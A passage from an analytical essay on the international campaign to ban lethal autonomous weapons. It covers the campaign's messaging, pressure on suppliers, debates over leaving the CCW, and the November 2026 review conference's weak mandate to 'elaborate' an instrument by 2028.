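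- Some supporters defined the weapons by their use of artificial intelligence, although the Red Cross had said that they do not necessarily need it.

Opponents of a treaty have used such weaknesses. In 2017 Russia argued that the lack of working examples was the main problem in the talks, and in 2018 China wanted governments to settle the weapons' technical characteristics first. In 2020 Christopher Ford, a senior US official, mocked the campaign for its imagery of "Skynet", the computer system that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Campaigners had tried to prevent this. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said he had asked journalists to stop illustrating every article with the Terminator and had "failed miserably".

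Solovyeva and Hynek show convincingly that the message was inconsistent, but their method cannot show that this is why there is no treaty. They chose which statements to examine, and they did not check whether supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans contradicted each other just as often. Russia and China also refused to join the cluster munition ban, which defines the banned weapons in detail. A clearer message might have removed an excuse without changing their minds. The study is more persuasive about undecided governments, which may want to know exactly what they would be giving up.

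The campaign's positions, which predate the study, partly answer it. Moyes said in the 2017 podcast that he did not see the lack of a definition as a problem at that stage, because it left more room for discussion. By 2021 the campaign had become more specific and wanted states to prohibit every system that uses sensors to target people, whether or not it contains artificial intelligence (Stop Killer Robots, 2021). Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledge that the campaign's newer definition, under which sensors rather than a person determine the exact target, time and place of an attack, is much closer to reality. That definition also makes it clearer than the term "killer robots" did which weapons the stigma applies to.

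Putting pressure on suppliers, as PAX did with cluster munitions, would still be hard. Cluster bombs have hardly any use outside war, so PAX could count any company that made an essential part as a producer. For autonomous weapons, the same rule might cover makers of cameras, processors and software that also go into cars and phones. Few banks would exclude all of these companies. If PAX listed only companies that assemble the finished weapons, banks could comply more easily, but many suppliers would face no pressure.

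Companies with civilian customers may care more about their reputation than arms manufacturers do. Solovyeva and Hynek report that 247 organisations, including Google DeepMind, had pledged since 2018 not to take part in making or trading lethal autonomous weapons. Struyk had hoped for this kind of help from business, although a company can sign such a pledge and still sell a component without knowing its final use. Solovyeva and Hynek also doubt that moral pressure on the market will last, because some experts believe that autonomous weapons could be more precise than existing ones and spare civilians.

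Proving that a weapon acted without human control is also difficult. Cluster munitions leave unexploded remnants behind, and the Monitor could report that Russia had used North Korean ones in Ukraine. An autonomous attack may not leave any such trace. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone deployed in Libya, was among weapons programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Its manufacturer, STM, said that a person remains involved in every attack. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that investigators can hardly tell afterwards whether a drone was operating autonomously.

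STM's denial suggests that some stigma already exists, since a company would have little reason to deny a feature nobody objected to. But Solovyeva and Hynek note that manufacturers may play down a weapon's autonomy to avoid criticism, or exaggerate it to attract buyers. So stigma could change how companies describe their weapons without changing what the weapons do.

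## Whether willing states should negotiate outside the CCW

In 2017 Struyk told the Future of Life Institute that an expert group at the CCW was "kind of like the portal to regulation", and that the campaign had applauded the decision to set one up. But the group's session planned for that August was cancelled because some governments had not paid their dues. Struyk wanted either a functioning expert group or more debate in the UN Human Rights Council or the General Assembly, but she did not call on governments to leave the CCW.

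Moyes went further on the same podcast. He pointed out that almost any state in the CCW can block even the agenda for future work, so the slowest governments set the pace. He proposed that sympathetic governments, international organisations and citizens' groups also meet separately, alongside the CCW, without having to produce a treaty of their own. He hoped they would build the kind of partnerships that had been fundamental to the earlier bans and return to the CCW with some momentum. Struyk replied by listing the progress so far, including the 19 states that had called for a ban, but did not take up his idea. Moyes, and later Human Rights Watch, therefore contributed more than she did to the lesson that blocked talks can move to another forum.

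### From parallel meetings to leaving

The CCW's parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons every year from 2014 to 2016, and the expert group finally met in November 2017. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles, which created no new obligations. At the review conference of December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 states, said there was an "urgent need" for a binding instrument. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States were among the states that opposed this, and the conference only asked the experts to consider possible measures.

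The talks went worse in 2022. In March Russia refused to adopt the expert group's agenda, saying sanctions kept its delegates from travelling to Geneva. The group lost two of its five days and spent the other three in closed informal sessions. In July Russia and India tried to stop citizens' groups from commenting on the draft report.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic concluded in 2022 that the CCW had gone as far as it could. They mainly blamed the consensus rule, but also the lack of a shared aim or deadlines and the attempts to exclude citizens' groups. Switching to majority voting, as Rosert and Sauer had recommended, would have solved only some of these problems.

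Human Rights Watch set out two ways to negotiate outside the CCW. Willing states could start an independent process, as they had done in Ottawa and Oslo, with help from UN agencies but outside the UN. Or the General Assembly could open negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The organisers of an independent process can demand a pledge from everyone who wants to negotiate, but they must find their own hosts and money. The General Assembly can decide by vote and includes more than 60 countries that have not joined the CCW, but every government that opposes a treaty could also take part in the talks.

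The proposed treaty was narrower than the comprehensive ban that Ekelhof and Struyk had demanded in 2014. It would prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. It would require states to maintain meaningful human control over all other autonomous weapons.

### Winning over the Netherlands

Both routes depend on governments willing to go first, and PAX had the most influence over its own. In October 2015 two official advisory councils, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, told the Dutch government that people must keep meaningful control over autonomous weapons, but advised against a moratorium. This was half a success for PAX, because the councils had accepted the campaign's main idea but not its main demand. The cabinet also rejected a moratorium, calling it unfeasible, and PAX kept asking for a treaty.

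By July 2022 the government had changed its position. The Netherlands joined six other European countries, including France and Germany, in a working paper that, according to Human Rights Watch, called for prohibiting weapons entirely without human control and regulating the rest. The Netherlands later chaired the expert group. According to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), published by Automated Decision Research, the killer robots campaign's monitoring project, the Dutch chair had been presenting and revising a "rolling text" of a possible agreement since 2024. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that this text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries supported that view.

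PAX may have contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much because France and Germany signed the same paper. The change also drew the Netherlands further into the CCW. The Dutch government chairs the talks, which gives it a reason to want them to succeed there, and it was not among the seven governments that proposed treaty negotiations in October 2026.

PAX had already seen that getting a government to attend treaty talks may achieve little. After a PAX petition, the Dutch parliament pressed the cabinet to attend the 2017 nuclear ban talks. The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part, and it cast the only vote against the treaty.

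### The case for staying

A treaty binds only the countries that join it. The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, so they would almost certainly stay away from a conference that required a pledge to adopt them. A treaty made without them might mainly bind countries that had no plans to build autonomous weapons. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty that bans them. The CCW, by contrast, includes China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States.

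The landmine talks are good evidence for this argument. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have accepted the amended mines protocol of 1996, but none has joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The protocol's rules are weak, but they apply to armies with some of the largest mine stocks in the world.

An all-or-nothing approach can also prevent partial rules. In November 2011, three years after the Dublin conference, the CCW's parties considered a protocol that would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States, which had stayed out of the Oslo process, wanted it. About 50 governments refused, largely because they feared it would make newer cluster munitions look legitimate. That fear was reasonable, but the refusal meant that countries outside the Convention on Cluster Munitions could go on using old weapons they might otherwise have had to give up.

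In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised staying in the CCW for the time being because supporters and a leading state were lacking.

### The reply from Ottawa and Oslo

Supporters of an outside process can answer that the earlier bans bound some countries that had the weapons. Britain, France, Germany and Japan all had cluster munitions and joined the convention. Support for the Oslo process also grew from 46 states to 107. If Norway had waited for China, Russia and the United States to agree to a ban, there would probably still be no convention.

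Membership of the CCW does not guarantee restraint either. Russia accepted the amended mines protocol in 2005 and has since used mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The CCW's parties have not adopted a new protocol on any weapon since 2003. So the opponents' presence is an advantage only if they eventually agree to something.

The charge of all-or-nothing thinking fits the campaign's early demand for a comprehensive ban better than it fits the treaty Human Rights Watch described in 2022, which would allow many autonomous weapons under conditions. Still, the cluster munition example shows that all-or-nothing thinking can remain a danger after governments adopt a strong treaty, because its members may then reject weaker rules for countries outside it.

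### The General Assembly track

States have used the General Assembly more to put pressure on the CCW than to replace it. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold informal consultations on autonomous weapons. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The consultations were held over two days in New York in May 2025. They resembled the parallel meetings Moyes had suggested eight years earlier, except that opponents could also attend and nobody had a mandate to negotiate.

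On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Support stayed about the same as in 2024, but Israel and the United States, which has the world's largest military budget, joined that year's three opponents. The resolution sent the matter back to Geneva, although the Assembly could have voted to open negotiations itself.

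### The review conference of November 2026

For campaigners, the CCW's seventh review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the clearest test of whether the forum could still produce a treaty. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Human Rights Watch had given up on the forum four years earlier, but its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued four days before the conference opened, urged the parties to take decisive action there.

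Governments were considering two main proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted the expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and submit a draft protocol that year, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028.

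The most detailed account of the week is also by Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that supports a treaty. On Monday Russia blocked the agenda, as it had in March 2022. Drawing on reporting by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) adds in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and that, to get around its veto, the other delegations continued informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

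By the middle of the week, 98 of the convention's 128 parties had taken the opposite side, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But by Thursday evening, Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, square brackets surrounded all the operative parts of the proposal. Some delegations wanted "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate", and "instrument" instead of "protocol".

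On Friday the draft briefly referred to a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework treaty. During the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one point after another:

- They first accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions, on the presumption that it would be a protocol.
- They then dropped that presumption.
- At about two in the morning they had a text that would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force left open.
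- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia had reportedly objected to both. Diplomats said in the corridors that its head of delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that Guterres had asked for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the same conference.

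The conference ended with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and to report back in 2028. Its wording is easier to judge next to the expert group's earlier instructions, which Human Rights Watch and Automated Decision Research quote:

| Year | What the parties asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
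| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The talks have moved somewhat, from possible measures to an instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the Swiss foreign ministry welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". The ministry had reason to praise the outcome, since a Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also spoke of a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that one could call the glass half empty.

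But in five years the parties have not settled whether the result will be binding. All three mandates include the words "by consensus", so any single government can still stop the experts from producing a protocol. The outcome was a failure by the standard Stop Killer Robots set before the conference, when it said that states should reject, as a "meaningless waste of resources", a mandate aimed at anything less than a protocol.

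The consensus rule also gave the supporters of a treaty a veto, so Russia's refusal only partly explains the outcome. They could have rejected the weak text and left Geneva without a mandate. According to Stanciuc, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the supporters softened their position in the last hours because they feared ending up with nothing. In NPR's *U.N. talks fall short of hopes for legally binding rules*, some negotiators told Foulkes (2026) that a compromise was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work.

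How much harm two more years of delay would do depends on how quickly the weapons spread. Foulkes writes that people still control, if only remotely, the drones now killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. ABC News reports activists' claims that drones have already attacked targets independently in a few cases. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told Foulkes that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build. If so, delay does more harm here than it did with cluster munitions, which only armed forces with aircraft, artillery or rockets could use in quantity.

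### How many states would come

The published counts of supportive states do not all measure the same thing:

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19 | A ban |
| 2022 | Over 70 | A treaty with prohibitions and restrictions |
| September 2026 | Over 70 | Negotiations based on the expert group's text |
| October 2026 | 130 | A new treaty |
| October 2026 | 163 | Negotiations on "an instrument" |
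| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The table does not show support for a ban growing from 19 states to 163, because a binding instrument could prohibit a few weapons and only regulate the others, and an "instrument" need not be binding at all. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey resisted binding rules in November, yet none of the four had voted against the General Assembly resolution three weeks earlier. The table's figures also cover different groups of countries. The CCW has only 128 parties, so the 130 supporters of a treaty must include some countries outside it.

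Journalists also confuse the categories. According to the Swissinfo report that Ziegler reproduces, nearly 100 countries were calling for "a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons", but the campaign itself claimed that 98 supported a binding instrument.

Even the lowest of the recent figures is well above the 46 states that endorsed the goal of a cluster munition ban in February 2007. There is also now a possible core group. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, four of the seven sponsors of the October proposal, helped Norway lead the cluster munition talks, and Belgium was in the core group on landmines. Rosert and Sauer's objection about numbers and leadership is therefore much weaker now.

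Negotiations outside the CCW need a government willing to launch them, as Norway did for cluster munitions on the last day of the 2006 review conference. Løvold ends his report by saying that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere, but neither he nor ABC News mentions any government announcing a new process in Geneva. Governments could still begin with the kind of meetings Moyes proposed, since the new mandate does not stop them from talking outside the CCW.

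Countries with advanced arms industries are less certain to follow them. Britain and Japan joined both earlier bans but now resist binding rules. France, which also joined both, asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. Without these four, a treaty on autonomous weapons would include fewer of the relevant producers than the cluster munition ban did. Until 2028, the four can answer any invitation by pointing to the talks in Geneva.
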